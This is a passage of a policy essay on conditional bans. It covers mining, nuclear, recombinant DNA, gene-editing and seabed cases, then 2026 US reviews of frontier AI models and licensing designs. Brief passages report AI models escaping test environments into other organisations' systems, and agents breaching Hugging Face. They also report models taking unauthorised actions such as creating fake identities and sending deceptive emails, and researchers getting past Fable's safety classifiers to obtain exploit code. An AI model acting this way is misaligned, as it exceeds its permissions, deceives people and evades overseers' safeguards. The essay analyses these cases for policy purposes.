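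No power company could meet this condition by itself, because the federal government is responsible for the waste. Companies therefore could not compete to prove safety, but they could seek an exemption. In February 1976, San Diego Gas & Electric applied to build a plant called Sundesert, and the project's supporters introduced a bill the next year to exempt it. The state Senate voted 21 to 10 for the exemption in January 1978. An Assembly committee rejected it because of concerns about waste, which ended the project, according to San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*. That March, the Energy Commission also refused three utilities' request to reconsider its negative finding on waste, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted.

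The US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new nuclear plants in 1983 on economic grounds. Only the federal government may regulate the plants' radiation safety, but a state may act on the concern that unsolved waste disposal could make them expensive. Since then, neither the Energy Commission nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has found that a disposal method has been demonstrated, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). The federal government was supposed to start collecting used fuel by 1998, but its planned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada ran into legal and technical problems. Finland has built a deep repository for its own waste, but California's law requires approval by a US agency.

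The ban is still in force. A bill introduced in February 2026 would have let California approve newer reactor designs with federal licences. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) linked the renewed interest to electricity demand from AI and the state's climate goals. Legislators then cut the bill back to require only a study, as ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reported. The governor signed it on 30 September. The Energy Commission must deliver the study by January 2028 and recommend any changes to the ban, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026).

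Illinois barred new nuclear plants in 1987 for the same reason as California, that the country had no permanent solution for the waste, according to the Washington Examiner's *Illinois governor to sign energy bill lifting moratorium on nuclear power plants*. It stopped waiting for one and legalised small reactors in 2023 and large ones from June 2026, as the American Nuclear Society's *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* reports. Five states ended bans on new reactors in the past decade and 11 still restrict them, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). No federal repository opened in that time, so none of the five can have ended its ban because one did. Supporters of nuclear power can reasonably reply that plants have stored used fuel on site for decades with little harm, but California and Illinois had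 made permanent disposal the condition, not safe storage.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA research combines genes from different organisms, often by inserting them into bacteria. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists, chaired by Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments until scientists understood the hazards better or knew how to contain them. These experiments included giving bacteria new toxins or genes from tumour viruses. Researchers generally complied.

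The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. They set out this position in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made detailed precautions a condition of its grants. Risky experiments required sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

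The pause ended before anyone had shown that the research was safe. One participant, the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, later asked how anyone could have measured the hazards without experimenting and taking some risk. Containment addressed this problem by letting scientists collect the missing evidence while limiting the damage if the research turned out to be dangerous.

Some people feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. To test this, NIH scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into the gut bacterium *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. A European group did a similar experiment at Porton Down, a high-security British laboratory, according to a recollection published by the European Molecular Biology Organization. The mice almost never became infected, and even the most infectious preparations were far less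 infectious than the virus itself. Meanwhile, infectious disease specialists had concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with added genes.

The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, decided how far to relax the rules, with advice from a committee of mostly scientists. The first major revision took effect in January 1979. Within a few years, scientists could do most routine experiments in ordinary laboratories. People outside the field also weighed the evidence. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study them. After several months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed with some extra precautions.

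Several teams did race under these rules to be first to clone the gene for insulin, a valuable drug. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They then repeated the work with a certified carrier and announced their success in May without mentioning the breach. The certified carrier was the less safe of the two, so the breach added little danger. A year later Genentech won the race to make human insulin in bacteria. It used DNA that chemists had built from scratch, which faced much lighter restrictions than DNA copied from human cells.

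The halt on recombinant DNA research is the strongest example of a conditional halt that worked. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA in the half-century since, and the rules became looser as the evidence improved. When a ban will lift for everyone, each laboratory may wait for others to prove safety. Public funding avoided this problem because the NIH and its European counterparts paid for safety experiments that benefited every laboratory.

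However, many of the European committee's members were not neutral judges, because they wanted to do recombinant DNA research themselves. They thought the NIH's approach was "just madness" because it was so strict. They seem to have been right, but scientists with the same interests could be wrong about a more dangerous technology. Researchers could also test the danger on a small scale, for example by checking whether a modified bacterium infected a few mice in a sealed room. A test of a superintelligence might not stay contained, and tests of weaker systems might not reveal what it would do.

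### The first gene-edited children

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad consensus in society that the proposed use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions, and neither it nor the summit named anyone to decide when they had been met. The US Congress went further and forbade the FDA to consider applications for clinical trials using edited embryos.

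In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV usually needs to enter human cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had reliable ways to prevent infection in such cases, so the editing offered little medical benefit. The edits also didn't reproduce the natural mutation known to protect against HIV, and some of the girls' cells may not have been edited.

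He told the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility "not just to make a first, but also make it an example". Chinese investigators concluded that he had sought fame and fortune, evaded supervision and used a forged ethics approval. The authorities had some motive to blame one man rather than the system that failed to stop him, but his secrecy and his public announcement fit their account. He had also found some support in changing guidance. His ethics paperwork cited a 2017 report from the US national academies suggesting that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions, but his project didn't meet those conditions.

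In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, and in 2023 the organisers of an international summit said that heritable editing remained unacceptable. Being first gained him neither a lasting market nor much scientific credit, and it led to tighter restrictions on those who came after him, at least for a time.

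The prospect of profit from embryo editing has since returned. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could prevent inherited disease. It said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless research showed the technique to be safe. Manhattan Genomics, a New York start-up, announced similar aims. That year three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. No company can obtain American approval while Congress maintains its bar on the FDA, so a company that believed it had proof of safety would have to get the law changed or go abroad.

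### The race to mine the deep seabed

Lumps of nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover parts of the Pacific floor. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining in areas that belong to no country. It has allowed companies to explore, but its member states have said that commercial mining should not begin until they adopt a mining code, which would include environmental rules. The condition is therefore a finished set of rules rather than proof that mining is harmless, although many governments want better evidence before they agree to the rules.

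A clause from 1994 lets a member state give the Authority two years to finish the rules if one of the state's companies intends to apply to mine. If the Authority misses the deadline, it must still consider an application. Nauru, a Pacific island state, used the clause in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm.

The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. The member states repeated that mining should not start without one, but they did not settle how they would treat an application submitted before then. Nauru's move may have strengthened opposition to mining. Palau and Fiji launched an alliance for a moratorium in 2022, and about 40 countries supported some form of pause by late 2025.

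In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that it would seek permits from the United States instead. The United States never joined the Convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, and the company applied five days later. The Authority objected that no country may on its own license mining in the shared seabed, but its members ended their July 2025 session without finishing the code. In January 2026 the US government let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining in a single process. The Metals Company promptly filed a new application under that process, aiming to start production in late 2027.

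The company wanted to be first, so it tried to use a deadline and then changed regulators, rather than competing to produce the best evidence of safety.

### Moving to a more willing jurisdiction

Aquila Resources had a similar option on land. While Wisconsin's law was in force, the company pursued a zinc and gold mine just across the river in Michigan, which issued a mining permit in December 2016, according to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *Recent and Potential Metallic Mining Projects in Wisconsin*. Water from the site would drain into the river that forms the border, so Wisconsin would share the pollution risk without controlling the permit. Preventive, the embryo-editing company, reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

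Researchers sometimes move to comply with a restriction rather than to escape it. In 1978 a Harvard team in the insulin race took its experiment to Porton Down because the rules required a laboratory with the highest level of containment.

Applicants with the weakest evidence are the most likely to leave. Suppose a licence at home is worth 100, while one abroad is certain to be approved but worth only 60 because of legal disputes and lost customers. A developer that gives itself an 80% chance of approval at home will stay, because the expected value of applying there is 80, but one that gives itself a 40% chance will leave. The home certifier would then see mostly strong applications and might conclude that its standard was working, while developers went ahead with weaker systems abroad.

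Applicants can also threaten to leave, and a government that fears losing an industry may relax its standard even if nobody has moved yet. For superintelligence, the home country would gain little by keeping its standard if an uncontrolled system abroad could harm it anyway. Frontier training runs are harder to relocate than an embryo laboratory because they need large data centers, but companies already build data centers in many countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is meant to prevent this by covering the main AI powers together, but it would fail if one of them decided to host the work.

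### The five cases compared

| Restriction | What had to be shown | Who judged | Did anyone try to be first? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin sulfide mines, 1998 | One mine run cleanly for ten years and one closed cleanly for ten | State regulator, then an administrative judge | One company applied, with no close rival | Repealed in 2017 with no final ruling |
| California nuclear plants, 1976 | A federally approved way to dispose of waste | State Energy Commission, subject to the legislature | One utility sought an exemption | Still in force; study due by 2028 |
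| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists at Asilomar, then the NIH | Yes, in the race for insulin | Pause ended with containment; rules loosened as evidence came in |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Safety, effectiveness and broad consensus | Nobody designated | Yes, He Jiankui | He broke it in 2018; condition still unmet |
| Deep-sea mining | A completed mining code | Member states of the Seabed Authority | Yes, The Metals Company | Code unfinished in July 2025; company turned to US law |

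No applicant in the five cases submitted proof that persuaded the designated judge to end the restriction. Wisconsin came closest to having such a procedure, but its only serious applicant left before a ruling. Applicants more often tried to get around the condition through an exemption, a deadline, secrecy or another country. The recombinant DNA rules are the exception, because scientists could do the forbidden work under containment and share what they learned.

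Five chosen cases aren't enough to estimate how often conditional bans end in each of these ways. These cases are well known partly because they caused conflict, and a ban that ended quietly after a convincing demonstration would attract less attention. The count also depends on which restrictions qualify as conditional bans. Including Illinois and the other states that lifted nuclear bans would add several repeals, while treating every new drug as banned until approved would add thousands of restrictions that ended with proof.

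## What happened when AI models were held back until judged safe?

In mid-2026 the US government made Anthropic withhold two AI models until officials were satisfied with their safeguards, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. These are the closest cases so far to a conditional ban on AI development, but the government restricted only the release of models the companies had already built. No rule stopped the companies from training stronger models while they waited.

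Restricting release leaves much of the danger unaddressed, because models have caused harm before release. OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to agents that were evaluating an unreleased model, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. These incidents happened during testing, and a certifier would want more testing.

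### A voluntary review

Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with government testers since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to the consultancy BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

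The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. That is about as long as the fastest review the FDA promised under its priority vouchers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Liu wants outside research centers to check this testing.

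The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. In its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration argues that advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises new security concerns, and that "overly burdensome regulation" would stifle innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that under a voluntary scheme, major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

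### Fable's withdrawal and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend against cyberattacks.

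Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national, including those living in the United States, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger, reporting that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government had overreacted, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's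 Fable* (2026). The researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, and Moussouris got access to the report through the company. But anyone with the report could repeat the comparison with other models, so the comparison is more credible than an unsupported assurance.

Officials had published no condition for lifting the controls, but Anthropic's account suggests that they were lifted in large part because of a technical fix. The company worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, found both extraordinarily strong.

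Anthropic's cooperation with the government also seems to have mattered. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that negotiations had brought "significant progress". He also cited the company's commitment to work with officials on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

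Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is an odd word for a system without licences. Approval regulation combines required tests with a veto, but the June order set up only the tests. The veto came from the export controls, which did not specify a test to pass.

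The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 1 July 2026). OpenAI delayed the wider release. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that companies can freely refuse such requests after what happened to Fable.

Approval on one danger gave little assurance about others. In July the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important safeguards to test their hacking skills. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos took 17 of them. The American review had focused on people misusing Fable, and a better filter on users' requests wouldn't necessarily stop a model from choosing the wrong target itself.

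### The private rulebook

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials met Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies to go over it. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with the meeting. According to Nolan, it covers closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. One source said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or the risk. Developers would submit models when they were nearly ready to launch, and a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, would review them. During the review, even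 the developer's staff would have limited access to the model.

The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Avoiding review could help companies that are trying to catch up. But some open-weight developers see the exclusion as a disadvantage, because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

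Smaller companies attended the August meeting, but one source told Nolan that only a handful of firms were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Critics warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Suppose, as in the earlier licence game, that the first applicant must spend an extra 70 to work out what evidence the certifier wants. If officials privately tell one firm, that firm can go first and gain 70 (100 − 30), while an outsider that goes first gains nothing. The real advantage was probably much smaller, because an outsider could release its model without a review, which a conditional ban would prevent.

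On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and right, including the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the secret framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules.

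Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but thinks the current arrangement may be worse. It argues that an established agency has to give public reasons and allow appeals, while an administration with neither obligation could punish companies it dislikes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank that favours free markets, likewise called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

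Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed hacking test could help attackers, and developers who know the questions can train their models to pass. The coalition accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework. But these risks don't explain why the public can't know which models the framework covers or who reviews them. Secrecy also does little to stop the largest developers from preparing for the test if they already know the thresholds.

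In October the framework was still unpublished. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to refer to all AI. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team would check that these controls worked, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent committee of the board would oversee the results.

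Unlike the June order, the accord covers training as well as release. But it is voluntary and sets no penalties, though the text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

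The accord originally had no timetable. In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

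The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must settle the standards for the controls. They will write those standards themselves. They will also choose the auditors, which raises the same problem of independence that India's pollution auditors faced. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs an assessment firm that could gain from stricter requirements.

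Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each company can still use as much computing power as it likes to make its models more capable. Audits might reduce the danger by making safety research more productive. But in Gan's model, companies respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement. Making the accord compulsory wouldn't change this, since its terms don't limit speed. The model can't show how well the audits would work, and a company that found serious problems might slow down for reasons the model leaves out.

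### Did companies race for clearance?

Public accounts of these events don't show any developer cutting its tests short to be cleared first. This is weak evidence about how developers would behave under a conditional ban, because clearance brought no reward comparable to being first under such a ban. The government's approval of Fable gave Anthropic no exclusive right to sell anything, and other companies could release models without approval.

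Anthropic released Fable only a week after the June order and two months before the framework was ready. The timing might suggest that it was trying to release the model before the review, but the company says it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. If so, it responded to time pressure by spending more, as firms do in the classic patent race, and not necessarily by testing less.

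The voluntary review gives developers more reason to avoid clearance than to race for it. If every leading developer waits 30 days, their order doesn't change, but one that skips the review gains up to 30 days on the others. A developer just behind the leaders might not have to wait, because its model might not count as state of the art. The burden of review therefore falls on the leading developers, as it does on the maker of the first medical device of its kind.

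A rival could also try to delay the leader by reporting flaws in its model. The Fable case doesn't seem to be an example, since Amazon's cloud service offers Anthropic's models and the two companies reviewed the evidence together. But under individual licences, a competitor would benefit from finding reasons to reject the first applicant. Such reports might be useful if the flaws were real and the certifier could tell which ones mattered.

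A company might also hold a model back without any certifier being involved. A model that deceived its users and went beyond its instructions would be a bad product as well as dangerous, so even a developer interested only in profit would have a reason to fix it before release. But a developer with a chance at the only licence to build superintelligence could lose much more by waiting.

### Influence over the judges

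Developers had many opportunities to influence the rules. Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI on its planned order before Trump signed it. Anthropic says that by 30 June it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order, so the work began about six weeks before the signing.

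After Fable was withdrawn, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. It also offered evaluations and tools that officials could apply to the whole industry. This help could improve the tests, and evaluators with little computing power of their own may need it. But it would also make them partly dependent on a company whose models they judge, and other developers might face tests that Anthropic had designed.

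OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord for the company. He and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation shows that a developer's leaders can afford to seek influence, but it doesn't show that the money changed any decision about a model.

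The strongest evidence against capture is that the government shut off Anthropic's newest models three days after launch, despite the company's work with officials on the order. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back, despite Brockman's donation. It sent Anthropic a legal order and OpenAI only a request, but this difference isn't good evidence of favouritism because the Amazon report concerned only Anthropic's model.

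Cato's worry about political punishment is the reverse of capture, in which a company sways its regulator. The public record doesn't show whether either occurred. The government published no expert report justifying the controls, and the main account of why it lifted them comes from Anthropic. Laffont and Tirole's model implies that interest groups have more power when legislators are poorly informed, which is a reason to take the coalition's request on behalf of Congress seriously.

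### A standard nobody had announced

When the government restricted Fable, it had not announced what level of risk would make a model too dangerous to release, or at what level it would let Fable return. It therefore had no announced standard to lower under pressure. The events are consistent with the Commerce Department having reversed a mistake, accepted a good fix, or settled for less than it first wanted.

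If Anthropic is right that older models could do the same things, the original restriction was a false rejection, lifting it was sensible, and the new classifier mainly made the product less useful. If the danger was serious, blocking one technique was a narrow remedy because someone might find another. Anthropic said when it launched Fable that making a model immune to such techniques is probably impossible, so a certifier would have to decide which failures to tolerate.

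Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to make that decision. Their draft would score each technique for bypassing safeguards on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same. A published scale would make it easier to notice when a regulator changed its mind. But these companies develop or sell the models that officials would judge, and they would have a say in what counts as severe.

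The one clear retreat came before any review began, when Trump rejected the May draft and signed a weaker order. There is less evidence about what officials would do with a finished model awaiting approval. Developers are supposed to submit models close to launch, when the pressure to approve is probably greatest. As long as the framework and its results remain private, it would be hard for outsiders to tell if officials relaxed the standard.

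## Which rules would weaken the incentive to rush?

Publishing the standard would help outsiders notice when officials relaxed it, but developers could still rush to meet it. Other rules could reduce what a developer gains by being first, make a hurried application less likely to succeed, or make a bad approval more expensive for the company that won it.

### Sharing the bill

Lifting the ban for every developer at once removes most of the first-mover prize, but each developer may wait for another to pay for the safety proof. In the earlier game, splitting the cost left each of the two firms with a gain of 35. If the law made each firm pay half the cost of a joint research programme, neither could save money by waiting.

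Public funding solved this problem for recombinant DNA, where the safety experiments covered methods that every laboratory could copy. Lifting the ban for everyone would be riskier if the proof of safety covered only one company's system. A joint programme would also give all developers a common interest in a favourable finding, so they might lobby for one together.

If no firm would prove safety without the prospect of an exclusive licence, a government could pay for the work. In the same game, a firm gains 20 by proving safety and 50 by letting its rival do it, so a payment of 30 would make the two equally attractive, and a slightly larger one would persuade a firm to do the work. A payment of 40 would give firms some reason to compete for it, but the advantage of going first would be 10, compared with 60 under individual licences.

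A large reward for "proof of safety" could attract developers with unsafe systems, just as a valuable licence would. A government could instead pay for specified tests regardless of the results, which would also remove one reason to hide bad ones. An August 2026 report by IFP, a think tank, recommends a narrower reward, in which philanthropists would fund prize competitions for technology that verifies what AI developers are doing. Judges could check such a tool more easily than a claim about superintelligence.

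### When to share a prize and hide progress

A government that offers a prize has to decide who gets it and what contestants learn about each other's progress. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies contests to produce an innovation that may turn out to be impossible. Giving the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed and announcing the success immediately works better than changing only one of those rules. But changing both, by sharing the prize and hiding progress, can work better still.

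A version of their two-period example shows why. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a workable safety method exists. Two developers can each make one attempt a year for two years. Each attempt costs 9 and, if the method exists, has a 50% chance of finding it. The total prize is 100. The table shows what a second attempt is worth, before its cost, to a developer whose first attempt failed. In the cases where results are public, the rival's first attempt has also failed.

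| Who gets the prize | Results public | Results hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First to succeed | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Everyone who succeeds, in equal shares | 7.5 | 10.4 |

When both developers know that both have failed, the chance that the method exists drops to 20%. Another attempt is then worth less than 9, so they give up. If results are hidden, a developer that fails doesn't know whether its rival succeeded. If the rival did, the method certainly exists, and half the prize is still available under sharing. That possibility makes a second attempt worthwhile. If the method exists, hiding results therefore raises the chance that someone finds it from 75% to 94%.

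For two contestants, Halac and colleagues find that this combination is better whenever half the prize would repay the effort of a contestant who knew success was possible. A very large prize easily meets this condition, but it also makes developers unlikely to give up under any rule, so the extra persistence may matter little for superintelligence. Hiding results has no benefit if the developers' methods are unrelated, because one developer's failure is then no evidence about the other's method.

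The deadline is the more useful feature for a conditional ban. Everyone who succeeds by then gets the same share, so finishing a month before a rival earns nothing extra. A second proof would also be a valuable check on the first, although it has no value in the model. But the model is about how hard contestants work and assumes that every success is real, so it can't show whether sharing a prize would make developers test more carefully.

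Real contests often have a reliable way to confirm success. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations and judged entries on data it kept private. A safety certifier would have no equally clear measure.

### Reviewing applicants together

A certifier could keep individual licences but treat everyone who applies within a certain period as equally first. The FDA did this for generic-drug companies that filed on the same day. A longer period would leave more time for testing.

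In the earlier testing example, a firm applied after one month because a rival might be certified first, which left a 16% chance of a flaw. Suppose the certifier waited until seven months after the first application, then judged all applications together. The firm could then complete all seven months of worthwhile testing no matter how early its rival applied, and the chance of a flaw would fall to 3%. A firm that needed eight months would still have a reason to rush.

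US financial regulators have reviewed competitors together. In January 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved 11 funds that hold bitcoin and trade on exchanges. Its staff were completing the registration of ten of them simultaneously, which the commission's chair, Gary Gensler, said would "help create a level playing field". All ten took effect on the day of the approval, according to the law firm Steptoe's *What Does the BTC ETP Approval Mean for the SEC's Regulatory Approach*. This shows that joint review is practical, though the regulator was judging similar financial products and didn't have to work out how to test a new technology.

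Companies may also try to avoid sharing first place. FDA Law Blog's *Rules?* (2024) describes how generic-drug makers used to send the FDA one patent challenge after another, hoping to become the sole first applicant. The agency responded with a rule that delayed the date from which a challenge could count.

Joint review has two main drawbacks. It delays a safe system whose developer was ready early, and it lets followers join after they see the pioneer apply. If followers can copy much of the pioneer's work within the window, developers may go back to waiting for each other. But the certifier would learn how many developers had taken the test, which it needs to know to judge whether the best result was partly luck.

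### Counting every test

A developer in a hurry could still run several sets of tests and submit only the best. To prevent this, a certifier could require developers to register each test before starting it and to report every result. Fewer shortcuts would then be worthwhile, because developers could no longer submit a good set of results and withhold the bad ones.

Registration doesn't help if a developer has already tried ten tests privately and registers the three that its system passed. To limit this, the certifier could add its own tests or draw some at random from a larger pool. The rule would also need to let testers investigate dangers they hadn't expected, as long as they reported what they found.

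A limit on retries would discourage premature applications, because each one would use up one of the developer's chances. If results are independent and the test passes 80% of safe systems, allowing two attempts instead of one would cut the share of safe systems permanently rejected from 20% to 4%, but it would also double an unsafe system's chance of passing from 0.1% to 0.2%. Developers could avoid the limit by making small changes to a model, so the certifier would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new system. Applicants would also have more reason to try to influence each decision, because it would matter more to them.

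Publishing failures would save other developers from repeating them, but it could also discourage developers from continuing, as in the contest above. It could make them less careful too, since firms in *Negative Results in Science* gathered more evidence when failures were likely to stay private. A reasonable compromise is to report every failure to the certifier immediately but wait until the review is over to publish it, unless it reveals a danger in systems already in use.

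### A licence that grows with the evidence

A single pass mark makes the last piece of evidence extremely valuable, because it can take a developer from no licence to a full one. Bates and colleagues propose a licence that works like a fair bet, with a value that rises with the strength of the evidence.

Suppose unsafe systems pass a certain test 10% of the time, safe systems pass it 80% of the time, and a bookmaker pays $10 for every $1 bet on a pass. Someone who bets $1 on a system they know to be unsafe only gets their dollar back on average, while a $1 bet on a safe system returns an average of $8.

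The payout per dollar is an example of an e-value, a measure of evidence that can't be negative and averages no more than 1 if the product is bad. Here, it is 10 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Under the proposed licence, a company may earn no more than the cost of its test multiplied by the e-value. A company that spent $10 million on a test could therefore earn up to $100 million if its system passed, and nothing if it failed. An unsafe applicant has a 10% chance of earning $100 million, so its expected profit after the cost of the test is zero, while a safe applicant's is $70 million.

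The company can then stake its licence on further tests. If it spends another $10 million and passes again, its new limit is ten times the sum of the old licence and the new spending, or $1.1 billion. The table shows the results for an unsafe applicant that stakes everything each time and stops at its first failure.

| Planned number of tests | Licence if it passes them all | Chance of passing them all | Average earnings | Average spending |
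|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $1.1 billion | 1% | $11 million | $11 million |
| 3 | $11.1 billion | 0.1% | $11.1 million | $11.1 million |
| 5 | $1.1 trillion | 0.001% | $11.1 million | $11.1 million |

An applicant with an unsafe system earns nothing on average, even though it can stop whenever it likes or take some of its profit before continuing. Starting again after a failure doesn't help, because it requires a new stake. This rule therefore discourages such applicants without a separate limit on retries, and unlike the cost-to-prize rule, it doesn't require the certifier to know the size of the prize.

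The licence would weaken the incentive to rush because a developer who applied first with weak evidence would gain little. Developers with good products needn't lose much. Bates and colleagues show that e-values for a good product typically grow exponentially with the amount of data, so the licence would soon cover everything the product could earn.

The scheme fits superintelligence badly. The certifier would have to know how often unsafe systems pass and to enforce the limit on earnings, which could be impossible if a developer used the system to gain power rather than sell it. Limiting profit also wouldn't limit harm as it might with drugs. A drug company with a low earnings limit would probably treat fewer patients, but an uncontrolled superintelligence could be just as dangerous if its owner were allowed to earn only $100 million. A certifier could instead allow larger training runs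 if developers provided stronger evidence, but the calculation that leaves unsafe applicants with no profit would no longer apply automatically.

### Withdrawal, liability and bonds

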